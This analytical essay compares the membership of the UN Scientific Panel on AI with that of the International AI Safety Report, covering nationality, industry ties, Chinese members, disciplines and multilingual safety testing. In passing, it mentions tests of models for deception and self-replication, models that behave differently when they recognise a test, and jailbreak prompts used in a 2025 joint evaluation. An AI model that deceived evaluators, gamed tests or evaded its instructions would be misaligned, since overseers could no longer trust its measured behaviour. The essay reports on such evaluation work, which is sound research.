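The nationality limit probably did not cause this shortage. Barral is French and Nickel is German. Frontier companies hire from all over the world, so Guterres could have appointed an Indian or a Brazilian from OpenAI without using an American seat. The limit on affiliations allowed two people from each company, but none has more than one. Perhaps few employees of these companies applied, since the work is unpaid and their employers may not like it. Guterres may also have avoided appointing them because independence from large technology companies was one of the few things the Global North and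 the developing countries agreed on during the negotiations.

The Safety Report's process is more exclusive than the UN Panel's, but it has no writers from frontier companies, so the Panel has more authors from industry. The Safety Report has writers from testing organisations such as Apollo Research, while no UN Panel biography mentions such an employer. This gap seems more important than the small number of Americans, because independent testers know how the models behave and have less reason to defend them. The Panel could easily have included a few of them within the limit.

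Oweke doubts that the UN Panel can stay free of industry influence with four technology employees among its members. But a strict ban on people from big technology companies would have excluded one of the four, Abebe Tadesse, who is one of only three members who clearly work in Africa.

### Did it bring local knowledge and support?

Those who want a broad panel argue that the effects of AI depend on local conditions, which outsiders easily miss. Some members clearly fit this argument. Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a group that works on African languages, and leads a research group on data science for social impact. Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre at Makerere University. Teo's models exist because large American models worked poorly in Southeast Asian languages. Mateen has run health projects in several parts of the world.

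The link is weaker for other members. Dieng's laboratory at Princeton works on AI and the natural sciences, and Ottley studies how people use data visualisations. Both subjects are useful to an assessment of AI, but neither gives a scientist special knowledge of the job market in Dakar or the schools on Saint Kitts. A member's nationality is weak evidence that they understand how a technology affects a country. Where they work is better evidence, and the subject of their research is better still, since a theorist in Nairobi may know no more about Kenyan farmers than a theorist in Toronto does.

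The other, political argument for breadth is that governments will ignore an assessment if they had no part in it. The vote only partly supports this. At least 81 of the 117 governments that voted in favour had no nationals on the list, while the United States had two and voted against.

Voting for an unpaid panel commits a government to very little, so using its findings would be better evidence of trust. The dialogue with the co-chairs in June 2026 offers a few hints about whether governments trust the panel. Brazil's delegate praised Teresa Ludermir's appointment and said that she embodied the approach Brazil had long advocated. This is the sense of ownership that Cash and colleagues expected from wider participation, though diplomats often give praise on such occasions. Uruguay, which has no member on the panel, spoke for the Group of 77 and China and asked how the UN Panel would bring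 in regional perspectives and local context, so the group evidently did not think that having 17 members from its own countries was enough.

These tests suggest that choosing members from many countries did little harm to the UN Panel's expertise but brought in less local knowledge than the list of countries implies. Scientists who had moved abroad are the main reason for both results. Guterres could appoint people from small and poor countries who had succeeded at leading universities, which kept the standard of expertise high but left fewer seats for people who work where evidence is scarcest.

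Requiring a minimum number of members who work in each region would be a better remedy than extending the limit of two to the country where members work. Extending the limit would remove five of the seven current members who work in the United States. If Kumar and Palmer stayed, those five would be the members from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal, a result that supporters of a broader panel are unlikely to want. A regional minimum would add people without excluding those who left their home countries.

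### Working groups and outside experts

No panel of 40 can know everything, however well its members are chosen, and some of the conflict between expertise and representation eases when members divide up the work. The UN Panel has seven working groups. According to Bengio's briefing, they cover:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy, including jobs and development
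- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing and child safety
- management, capacity building and reliability

Members ranked the working groups and chose the one where they thought they could contribute most. They can all read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group has a volunteer who keeps it on schedule but has no extra say over the text. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, meets weekly and makes urgent decisions about the text.

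This lets a specialist in language models concentrate on capabilities while others examine farming or schools. But if the members who know developing countries best gather in the groups on applications and the economy, the group on AI science will hear less from them, even though it has to decide what counts as good performance and for whom. Bengio did not say who had joined which group. The editorial group is open to every member, but it holds extra weekly meetings, and some members of the unpaid panel have much more time for them than others.

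Outside experts could fill many of the remaining gaps. The limit of two does not apply to them, so the UN Panel could consult ten Americans who test frontier models, or ten economists in Dhaka, without giving any of them a vote. The resolution allows only informal consultation. Bengio said the members might set up a mechanism for consulting experts and other interested groups, but as of June this was only a possibility.

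Informal advice also creates problems. At the same meeting, the EU (2026) asked how the UN Panel would avoid bias when consulting outsiders and how it managed conflicts of interest in practice. It also wanted safeguards to keep members' employers out of internal discussions. The Safety Report at least names the companies and civil society groups that comment on its drafts, and the UN Panel could easily do the same.

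The panel can probably rely on outside advisers more for frontier expertise than for local knowledge. A company engineer can explain how a model was trained, and the members can compare the answer with other evidence without giving the company a say in the conclusion. But someone who studies informal work may first have to get the subject onto the agenda, which is easier for a member than for an outside adviser.

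### Members with a role in both bodies

At least five UN Panel members have also worked on the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Ludermir and Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has been India's nominee to its Expert Advisory Panel. Heidari helped write the January 2025 edition. Marivate has a looser link, as a co-founder of Lelapa AI, one of the outside reviewers of that edition.

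Because of the overlap, some members already knew the literature and the arguments about it when they began their first report, and they can help the two bodies avoid duplicating work. But the overlap also makes agreement between the two reports less informative. If both warn about loss of control over AI, governments are hearing partly from the same people. In particular, Bengio leads the Safety Report and helps to lead the UN Panel, although he has much less control over the Panel's text than over the Safety Report's.

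Ludermir and Ravindran moved in the other direction, from commenting on the Safety Report to writing for the UN Panel, where they have the same formal say over the text as any other member. They have not changed their nationality, employer or field, but they now have considerably more influence over what governments read. Counts of countries cannot show this difference because Brazil and India appear in the lists of both bodies.

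## Chinese scientists in the Safety Report and the UN Panel

None of the people known to have worked on both the Safety Report and the UN Panel is Chinese. China's contributors to the Safety Report include two Tsinghua University professors who had written about AI risk with Bengio before the report existed. China's two members of the UN Panel, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, made their careers in industrial AI and cloud computing and now run government-backed research institutes. Song and Wang have more say over what their panel publishes than the Chinese contributors have over the Safety Report, but most of those contributors have been part of the international debate about AI safety for longer.

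### Who they are and what they could do

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and, as a guest at the summit, could nominate one adviser to the Safety Report. When the UK government presented the Expert Advisory Panel in February 2024, it counted China among the "leading AI nations" whose expertise the report would use.

| Person | Workplace and field | Position | Say over the text |
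|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences; brain-inspired AI, ethics and governance | China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel | Comments on drafts |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University; theoretical computer science | Senior adviser to the Safety Report | Comments on a draft |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University; AI in industry | Senior adviser to the Safety Report | Comments on a draft |
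| Kwan Yee Ng | Concordia AI; AI safety and governance | Writer for the Safety Report | Drafts text and shares in the team's decisions |
| Song Haitao | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute; robotics and industrial AI | UN Panel member | One of 40 authors |
| Wang Jian | Zhejiang Lab; cloud computing | UN Panel member | One of 40 authors |

China's nominee on the UK government's list of July 2025 is Zeng, a researcher rather than an official. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list only the nominating countries and refer readers to a website for the names, so the edition alone doesn't show whether Zeng still had the seat.

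Zeng has spoken openly about the dangers of AI, which may surprise readers who expect Chinese nominees to play them down. He led the group behind the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 and has since worked on the AGILE index of national AI governance. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term.

That October, Guterres appointed Zeng to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that advised the UN on how to govern the technology. The other Chinese member was Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Unlike the experts on the Safety Report and the UN Panel, they could recommend policies. In September 2024 the advisory body called for an international scientific panel on AI, so Zeng and Zhang helped propose the panel on which Song and Wang now sit.

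Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before he became dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2023 both wrote a paper with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on managing the risks of rapid AI progress.

Yao and Zhang could only comment on the text, while Ng, in the wider writing group, helped decide its content. Ng may not be the group's only writer who follows Chinese AI closely, because another member, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, studies Chinese AI policy. An outsider can read Chinese papers and regulations but probably hears less about what a laboratory tried and chose not to publish.

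"Chinese scientists" is a slightly imprecise label for these people. The Safety Report lists its writers' workplaces but not their nationalities, and *Wuzhen Summit* (Jiang and Cao, 2024) describes Zhang as Chinese-American.

### Song, Wang and their official ties

Song, born in 1986, returned to Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2019 to set up the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the university and the city government support. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) credits the institute with helping to start more than 20 technology companies. Song co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots. He also heads China's side of a working group on computing and AI under BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies.

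The university's English page also calls him president of the university, apparently because of a mistranslation. KenaliTv's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* mentions only his affiliation with the institute. The institute is easy to confuse with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a separate organisation that does much of China's published safety testing.

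Wang is 24 years older and better known. He founded Alibaba Cloud, and since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, which the Zhejiang provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a new AI Experts Committee with Wang as its chief expert. According to Jiang and Cao, the committee is meant to help promote China's perspective on how to govern AI. Its roughly 170 members include the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and delegates from the American chipmaker AMD, so membership doesn't prove that someone speaks for Beijing, though Wang, as chief expert, is presumably closer to the regulator than most members.

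This is hard to learn from the UN's biographies. Wang's biography mentions Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab but not the committee. Song's names no employer and describes him as connecting technical innovation with "high-level policy-making and industrial transformation".

The UN hasn't said who nominated Song and Wang. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists China with "two nominations", but the phrase probably just means two names, because it lists the United States in the same way and the American government voted against the whole list. Ukraine's delegate described Neznamov as Russia's nominee at the February meeting, and the UN's summary contains no similar remark about Song or Wang. China stated its position in a joint statement with the Group of 77 (2026), which said selection should be "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based". Beijing very likely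 approved of both candidates, because men who run publicly funded institutes would be unlikely to apply against its wishes. This inference would also fit candidates who applied through the open call on their own initiative.

Some Chinese scientists on the Safety Report have links to the government, so it would be too simple to contrast them as independent academics with state appointees at the UN. Zhang is a member of the same committee as Wang. Yao is a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) describes as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises its government. Other leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support, which Carnegie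 finds credible, though it can't establish the exact relationship. Zeng owed his seat directly to the government, but experts from other countries have official ties too.

The two groups differ more clearly in their subjects. Nothing in the public biographies of Song or Wang suggests that they have tested language models for dangerous behaviour. Song's team has contributed to proposals for international safety standards for humanoid robots, but rules to prevent physical injuries such as crushed hands have little to do with loss of control over AI. Song and Wang know how large organisations build computing infrastructure and use AI in factories, which suits a panel that must assess opportunities as well as risks. The UN Panel could have had both kinds of expertise within the limit of two members per nationality if one seat had gone to a Chinese safety researcher.

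### Why China's government prefers the UN

In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at China's foreign ministry, told a meeting in Xi'an that China had always supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. Sun (2026) praised the creation of the UN Panel in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* and didn't mention the Safety Report. China's delegate didn't mention it either at the General Assembly's dialogue with the co-chairs in June, though the British delegate, who spoke next, did.

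China's preference for working through the UN predates the UN Panel. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced two weeks before the Bletchley summit, supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, welcomed the UN Panel and gave the official reasons for this preference. He argued that all countries have a right to develop AI and to take part in decisions about it, and that governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also called for resistance to "the overstretching of the national security concept", probably a reference to American restrictions on chip exports. Ambassador Jia Guide repeated China's support for the UN's role in Geneva the following July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

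China has reasons of interest as well as principle to prefer the UN. On the Safety Report it has one of 32 advisory seats, the same as Rwanda, in a process that British officials help to run. At the UN it has two authors, as many as the United States, and it negotiates alongside a bloc of 134 developing countries. China would favour the UN even if it did not care whether poor countries had a voice, so its preference is weak evidence about its motives.

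China also works outside the UN. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Reuters report cited in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a brief from MIRI, an American institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Sun now counts that organisation among China's achievements.

China's priorities for the UN Panel mostly concern development. In February, its delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". In June, according to the UN's automatic transcript, its delegate warned against an "AI Iron curtain" and asked for more sharing of AI knowledge and open-source technology. Chinese companies publish many of the most widely used open models, so they would benefit along with users.

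The Chinese delegate also wanted the report's recommendations to be "practical, effective, and actionable". About an hour earlier, Bengio had told the same meeting that the UN Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China had also raised the question of recommendations, but India, a member of that group, urged the Panel to avoid policy prescription.

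Sun took the risks seriously in his speech. He said that AI must always remain under human control and mentioned models that reportedly could attack critical infrastructure. Chinese academics also paid attention to the UN Panel's work. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) appeared five days after the Panel's report.

### The American charge of authoritarian influence

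When Lovelace opposed the UN Panel in February, AP quoted her warning of "authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies". She very likely had China in mind.

The best evidence for her view is Song and Wang's other work. Wang leads a committee that exists partly to promote China's view of AI governance. Shanghai Jiao Tong University praises Song for "advocating for Chinese perspectives" in international discussions of AI policy. Outsiders can hardly check their promise to take no instructions from a government, because the UN doesn't have to publish members' declarations of interest.

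Members also don't need instructions to influence the report, since a few of them could help block a finding without readers learning of it. Ressa came close to acknowledging this in June, when she told governments that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center" and that the members would be at least as concerned as the report suggested.

At their April meeting in Madrid, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI added a final step in case one person held up the whole report over a single statement. Each member could read the full text and either accept it or record a disagreement at the end. Bengio said that nobody recorded one and that no member can veto the majority view. The Panel's July report lists both Song and Wang, so they accepted the same text as everyone else.

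Other facts count against the charge. The UN Panel's members set up a working group on human rights, information and democracy, and one of the Panel's co-chairs is a journalist who says her own government used to try to jail her. Beijing would probably not have chosen either. China asked for recommendations and didn't get them. The Panel does cover capacity-building, which China wanted, but dozens of developing countries wanted it too, so nobody could trace the topic to Beijing.

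Some of China's language is ambiguous. Its delegate asked the UN Panel to uphold "scientific neutrality", and Russia's asked for a politically neutral text. Both could be read suspiciously, as requests to say nothing about state surveillance, but France also stressed neutrality in a speech that urged the members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm. The most obvious gap in the UN Panel's work, military AI, comes from the Assembly's mandate and shields the United States from scrutiny as much as China.

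The United States also declined to endorse the 2026 Safety Report, which had one writer at a Chinese organisation and a secretariat mostly from a close American ally. Fear of Chinese influence can't explain much of that decision, and it may not explain much of the vote against the UN Panel. Lovelace also told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", an objection that would apply even to a panel with no Chinese members.

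So far, the case for authoritarian influence rests on the identities of two of the 40 members. Public information about how the members wrote their report gives this case little support, although a few published drafts would be much better evidence than the co-chairs' assurances.

### How Chinese research reaches the assessments

Chinese research can enter an assessment without any Chinese authors on the panel. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, a trade news article, reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found China leading in AI research output and citations and the United States leading in top models. Those totals cover all of AI, including a great deal of work on subjects such as factory inspection that would not belong in a report on frontier risks, so they are a poor guide to how much Chinese work such a report should cite.

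Language is probably a fairly small barrier for technical papers, because leading Chinese researchers publish most of their important results in English. The material around the research, such as draft standards, court decisions, guidance from regulators and studies of local labour markets, tends to stay in Chinese. A team that reads only English could therefore follow Chinese work on model behaviour fairly well and still misunderstand how China governs AI. Counting the Chinese-language items in a bibliography would mostly measure knowledge of that governance.

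Concordia AI has done a lot to make Chinese safety work accessible to foreigners. Since 2023 it has published *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of English-language surveys of technical research, policy and company practice. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results using two thresholds, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. It reported that some models had crossed a yellow line but none a red one.

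Tests like these are useful to an assessment because they apply the same thresholds to models from several developers. Their main weakness is that the laboratory that ran them also helped set the thresholds, so an independent team should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the reassuring part of the result.

Ng is well placed to bring this work to the writing team's attention, but Ng's employer produced part of it. Writers from Epoch AI and Apollo Research are in the same position. Many others on the team know American and British research and can challenge those writers, but fewer would notice if Ng overrated a Chinese study or missed an important one.

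Chinese developers have less contact with the Safety Report's writers than their competitors do. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 companies for reviewing the 2026 edition, none of them Chinese. The list doesn't show whether Chinese companies declined or were never invited. OpenAI had a chance to correct any mistakes about its models before publication, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not have that chance through the official review.

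The open release of many Chinese models partly makes up for this. Anyone with enough compute can download a DeepSeek model and test it without the company's permission, which is impossible with most leading American models. DeepSeek also submitted its R1 paper to peer review at *Nature*, which published it with safety test results in September 2025.

But outsiders can't learn from a downloaded model how its developer tested it before release, what went wrong, or what the company would do if it found a dangerous capability. The Safety Report's writers depend on companies to publish this information. The 2026 edition counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, and a developer without one gives the writers much less to assess.

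### Obstacles, known and suspected

The best-documented obstacle is a leading AI conference's decision to bar some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, for which the organisers cited an American sanctions list. In late March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for scientific societies, and several other groups announced a boycott of the conference. *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, from China's state news agency Xinhua, doesn't name the conference. CoinGeek identifies it as NeurIPS and adds that the rule also kept these scholars from reviewing papers. In April, 16 societies under the association issued a joint statement against "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'".

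The ban affected only certain scholars. A widely observed boycott would keep far more Chinese papers out of the conference, and assessment writers find much of their evidence at such events. They could still read the papers online, but they would be less likely to meet the researchers or hear about the work from colleagues. The effect would depend more on how many researchers stayed away than on what either side announced.

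The other obstacles are real, but their effect on these two assessments is conjecture. The UN's application form was in English, which may have discouraged some Chinese candidates, though it evidently didn't stop Song and Wang. Time differences are at least an inconvenience. The Assembly's afternoon vote in New York took place at 4 a.m. in Beijing, and a panel that meets online two or three times a week can't find hours that suit Minnesota, Vienna and Shanghai equally well. Visa problems could have kept Chinese contributors from attending meetings in person, but neither body's public accounts suggest that they did.

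American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, and the laboratories must divide these chips between training and safety tests. A shortage could plausibly reduce testing, or it might lead laboratories to invest more in low-compute tests of existing models. Joining an assessment requires hardly any compute because the members read other people's studies.

Political sensitivity is the hardest obstacle to judge, because people rarely say that they are avoiding a subject. The extinction risk from AI is clearly not taboo in China, given what Zeng told the Security Council and what a foreign ministry official now says about human control. State surveillance and censorship are more likely to be taboo. Chinese scientists might prefer not to argue about either in a text that carries their names, and foreign organisers might hesitate to ask them to. The UN Panel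 could make this easier to judge by publishing who belongs to each working group, because members of the group on human rights, information and democracy would have had to discuss such subjects in detail, while members of the group on the economy could mostly leave them to others.

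## Machine learning researchers and other disciplines on the two bodies

Song Haitao and Wang Jian work in computing, as do 30 of the other 38 members of the UN Panel. The Panel has to assess how AI affects jobs, schools, human rights and children, but it has one social scientist, one philosopher and no practising economist. The Safety Report covers a narrower set of risks but has a more varied team of writers.

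### A count by main field

The table counts each person once, under the field they mainly work in now. It counts people who work on AI policy, or on AI within another field such as medicine, under the discipline they trained in, where that is clear. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, counts under computer science because he now leads the development of language models. Bilal Mateen, a physician in charge of AI at the health organisation PATH, counts under health.

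| Main field | UN Panel | Safety Report writers | Safety Report senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and other computer science | 32 | 10 | 17 |
| Natural science and other engineering | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Health | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Economics | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Other social science | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Journalism | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI policy, forecasting or risk management, discipline unclear | 0 | 12 | 2 |
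| **Total** | **40** | **33** | **24** |

The UN Panel's column is based mostly on the UN's biographies, and an independent count supports it. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found "a clear bias towards computer science and engineering", with two members in physics and one each in philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. His total of eight people outside computing matches the column's. He doesn't name them, but the member in English is presumably Ressa, and the one in law is presumably Neznamov, whose UN biography mentions AI governance but no law degree.

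The Safety Report lists its writers' employers but not their disciplines, so the columns for it are rougher. They are based on the work each person is best known for, and checking everyone's CV would probably move several people to a different column. The 12 writers without a clear discipline include staff at Epoch AI, Forethought and SaferAI, who study how fast AI is advancing, what might go wrong and how companies manage the risks. Even if all 12 were computer scientists, computing would account for only two thirds of the writers (22 of 33), compared with four fifths of the UN Panel.

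I would have expected the opposite, because the UN Panel's mandate is much broader. The selection criteria probably explain much of the result. According to UN Geneva (2026), Amandeep Gill told journalists that the candidates had "globally recognised expertise in AI", with geography and gender as further considerations. A machine learning professor easily meets that standard, but an economist who has spent 20 years on labour markets and three on AI may not.

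The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its disciplines as core technical AI, applied AI and infrastructure, and AI policy and ethics. These are all parts of one field, and a computer scientist could hold a seat in any of them. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* also mentioned public health, child development and human rights when Guterres presented the list of members. The UN Panel has only one or two members in each of these specialities.

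Computer science is a broad field. Juho Kim studies how people interact with AI, Aleksandra Korolova studies its effects on society, and Piotr Sankowski works on algorithms. Mennatallah El-Assady, another computer scientist, said in an interview carried by NE Herald that the members were "not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field". But researchers can be interested in how AI affects workers or children without being trained to study those groups.

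The gap in economics is the most surprising, because one of the UN Panel's seven working groups covers the economy, including jobs, though Teo could help there. The biographies identify no political scientist, anthropologist or education researcher either. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies supported the members. Two were from the UN's human rights office, and none were from the International Labour Organization.

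The Safety Report has two economists among its writers, Sam Manning and Lucia Velasco, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT among its senior advisers. Bengio and colleagues also thank the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek for informal reviews. The writing team has no clear specialist in law or health. This gap matters less than it would have in 2025, because the 2026 edition drops privacy, copyright and bias as topics.

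### Three ways to study AI and jobs

Employment is an example of how a discipline can shape a finding. The UN Panel describes a chain from the technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes, and different kinds of researchers study different parts of it.

A benchmark study covers the start of the chain. Computer scientists give models a fixed set of tasks and score the answers. GDPval, a 2025 benchmark that the UN Panel cites, uses tasks with economic value. Such a study can show that a model writes a legal memo about as well as a trained person, and how quickly models are improving. It can't show whether a law firm will buy the model, who will check the memo, or whether a junior lawyer will lose her job or take on more clients.

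Economists use payroll records to study how AI affects employment. They sort occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare employment across the groups over time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did this for the United States in 2025, and their study is the source of the UN Panel's figure of a roughly 15% fall in young workers' employment relative to other workers. This doesn't mean that 15% of these young people were dismissed, since many firms may just have hired fewer beginners.

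Payroll data can show how large a change was and whom it affected. The cause is harder to establish, because higher interest rates or too much hiring in earlier years could hit the same occupations at the same time. The data also leave out workers who aren't on a payroll, who are the majority in many developing countries.

A workplace ethnographer spends months in an office or a market, watching people work and asking them about it. She might learn that a manager stopped recruiting juniors because senior staff now draft with a chatbot, or that the manager would have cut the posts anyway and blamed AI because it sounded better. The UN Panel calls the second possibility "AI washing" and warns about it in layoffs that companies attribute to AI. An ethnographer can also study traders and domestic workers who aren't on any payroll. But she can't tell from one workplace how common any of this is.

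The UN Panel treats the difference between this fall and the near-zero effects in Denmark as evidence that institutions matter. Institutions may well matter, but these two results don't establish that, because the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25 and the UN Panel gives no age limit for the Danish one.

Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the exposed jobs in both countries. If their employment fell by 15% and no one else's changed, total employment in those jobs would fall by 1.5%. The same thing could be happening in both countries, and a study of young workers would find a large effect while a study of all workers found almost none. Testing the institutional explanation would require comparing the same ages, occupations and years in both countries, and then finding out what employers did differently.

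A labour economist on the UN Panel would probably have questioned the comparison with Denmark, and might have caught two smaller errors. The chapter on the economy presents both employment results as evidence about productivity, but a firm can produce more per worker without cutting staff. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States.

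These are minor mistakes in a report that 40 people wrote in three months. The chapter covers the main disputes among economists fairly well, including why forecasts of AI's contribution to growth differ so widely. The members evidently read outside their own fields.

### Should technical experts be in the majority?

Bommasani (2025), a computer scientist and one of the Safety Report's writers, argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the machine learning community should lead the search for consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, organise it. He reasoned that a consensus is legitimate if scientists with the right expertise form it and other scientists can easily take part, and that no other venue meets both conditions as well. The paper predates the UN Panel and doesn't assess it.

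A technical majority is also useful for interpreting test results. The best models now correctly answer around 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. Someone has to judge whether the models saw the answers during training or behaved differently because they recognised a test. The UN Panel describes both problems, and few lawyers or economists could detect either.

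Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, also wanted technical experts to write the UN's assessments, and thought the results should be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". But they used "technical" broadly, since they expected working groups on AI risk and on sustainable development to need experts from different disciplines. Technical experts would still have to make decisions that are partly value judgements, such as how many pages to give job losses and how many to give loss of control.

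Bommasani offers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for NeurIPS, but the panel's example supports mixing disciplines more than it supports a technical majority. Its organisers choose authors partly for disciplinary diversity and divide them into three groups, which cover physical science, impacts and ways of limiting climate change. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS relies heavily on the AI industry for money, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

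He points out that the Safety Report's writers may cite work that hasn't been peer reviewed, and must judge its quality themselves. This makes their training more important. A machine learning researcher can usually tell a careful preprint from a careless one on model behaviour, but probably not on wages, and the reverse is true for an economist.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) come closest to the opposing case in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, although they ask for clearer methods rather than more social scientists. They object that the UN Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and says much less about the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. They write that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They also find it inconsistent that the Panel criticises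 developers for testing their own models but then relies on the developers' benchmark scores.

Kherroubi Garcia argues more generally for variety. He borrows the philosopher Mary Midgley's comparison of human life to a badly lit aquarium that each science sees through a different small window.

The match between the report and its members' interests doesn't prove bias, because researchers may have chosen to study catastrophic risk after looking at the evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face, in the same month as the report, gave some support to the emphasis on that risk. The UN Panel also devotes two of its seven chapters on individual subjects to human rights, culture and child safety. But Tucker and colleagues are right that readers can't tell why the members ranked topics as they did, and a panel with more varied training would give readers less reason to wonder whether members' interests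 shaped the ranking.

Sonia Livingstone is the only specialist in children's digital lives on the UN Panel, yet children's rights appear in the heading of one of the report's eight main findings. The members also cite her work and plan a brief on child safety. This suggests that a field doesn't need many seats to have influence, though perhaps many members would have wanted this focus on children without her. I still think a technical majority is reasonable for a body that has to judge frontier models, provided that every major subject has at least two specialists who can challenge each other. By that standard, the UN Panel has enough physicists but too few economists and lawyers.

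### Countries and disciplines when seats are few

Choosing members for breadth across both fields and regions limits the number of seats for computer scientists. The eight fields named in the table and the UN's five regional groups make 40 combinations, which happens to be the number of seats on the UN Panel. If Guterres had filled each combination once, the Panel would have had five computer scientists to assess frontier models.

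The UN Panel's range of countries seems to have had little effect on its range of disciplines. Fourteen of its 17 members from the Global South are computer scientists, including seven of the eight from Africa, as are 16 of the 21 from countries other than China and the Global South. The four members affiliated with ELLIS come from Egypt, Finland, Germany and Poland but belong to the same community of AI researchers. The Safety Report has a fair mix of disciplines but draws on a small number of countries.

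The supply of specialists explains part of this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 whose region is known, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. The organisers may have missed people outside their own networks, but Africa probably has few AI risk researchers.

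Economists, lawyers and public health specialists are much easier to find in the Global South than AI researchers. Universities, central banks and ministries there employ people who know how local workers find jobs and what they earn. For a subject like employment, looking beyond AI researchers would make it easier to recruit people who work in developing countries. For loss of control or biological weapons, broadening the range of disciplines makes it harder to broaden the range of countries, because there are few specialists and most of them work in the same places.

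Working groups with their own members could ease the competition. Morse and colleagues proposed that a central committee recruit further experts for four such groups, to balance regions and disciplines across the whole body. The UN Panel's seven groups all draw on the same 40 members, so a labour economist from Dhaka who is not a member can join the group on the economy only as an informal adviser.

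## Safety tests across languages and the gaps in the evidence

A labour economist from Dhaka who was a full member of the UN Panel would still have to rely on other people's studies, and probably few of those cover Bangladesh. Safety research has a similar gap because researchers test models mostly in English. Assessors therefore have little evidence on whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili, a question that a group of governments tried to answer in 2025.

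### The joint exercise of 2025

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK tested two models in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025) presents the exercise and lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as lead authors. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results. Qinghua Lu, one of the contributors, now sits on the UN Panel.

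The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The testers took 699 prompts from three existing collections. These covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). Some prompts were harmless questions.

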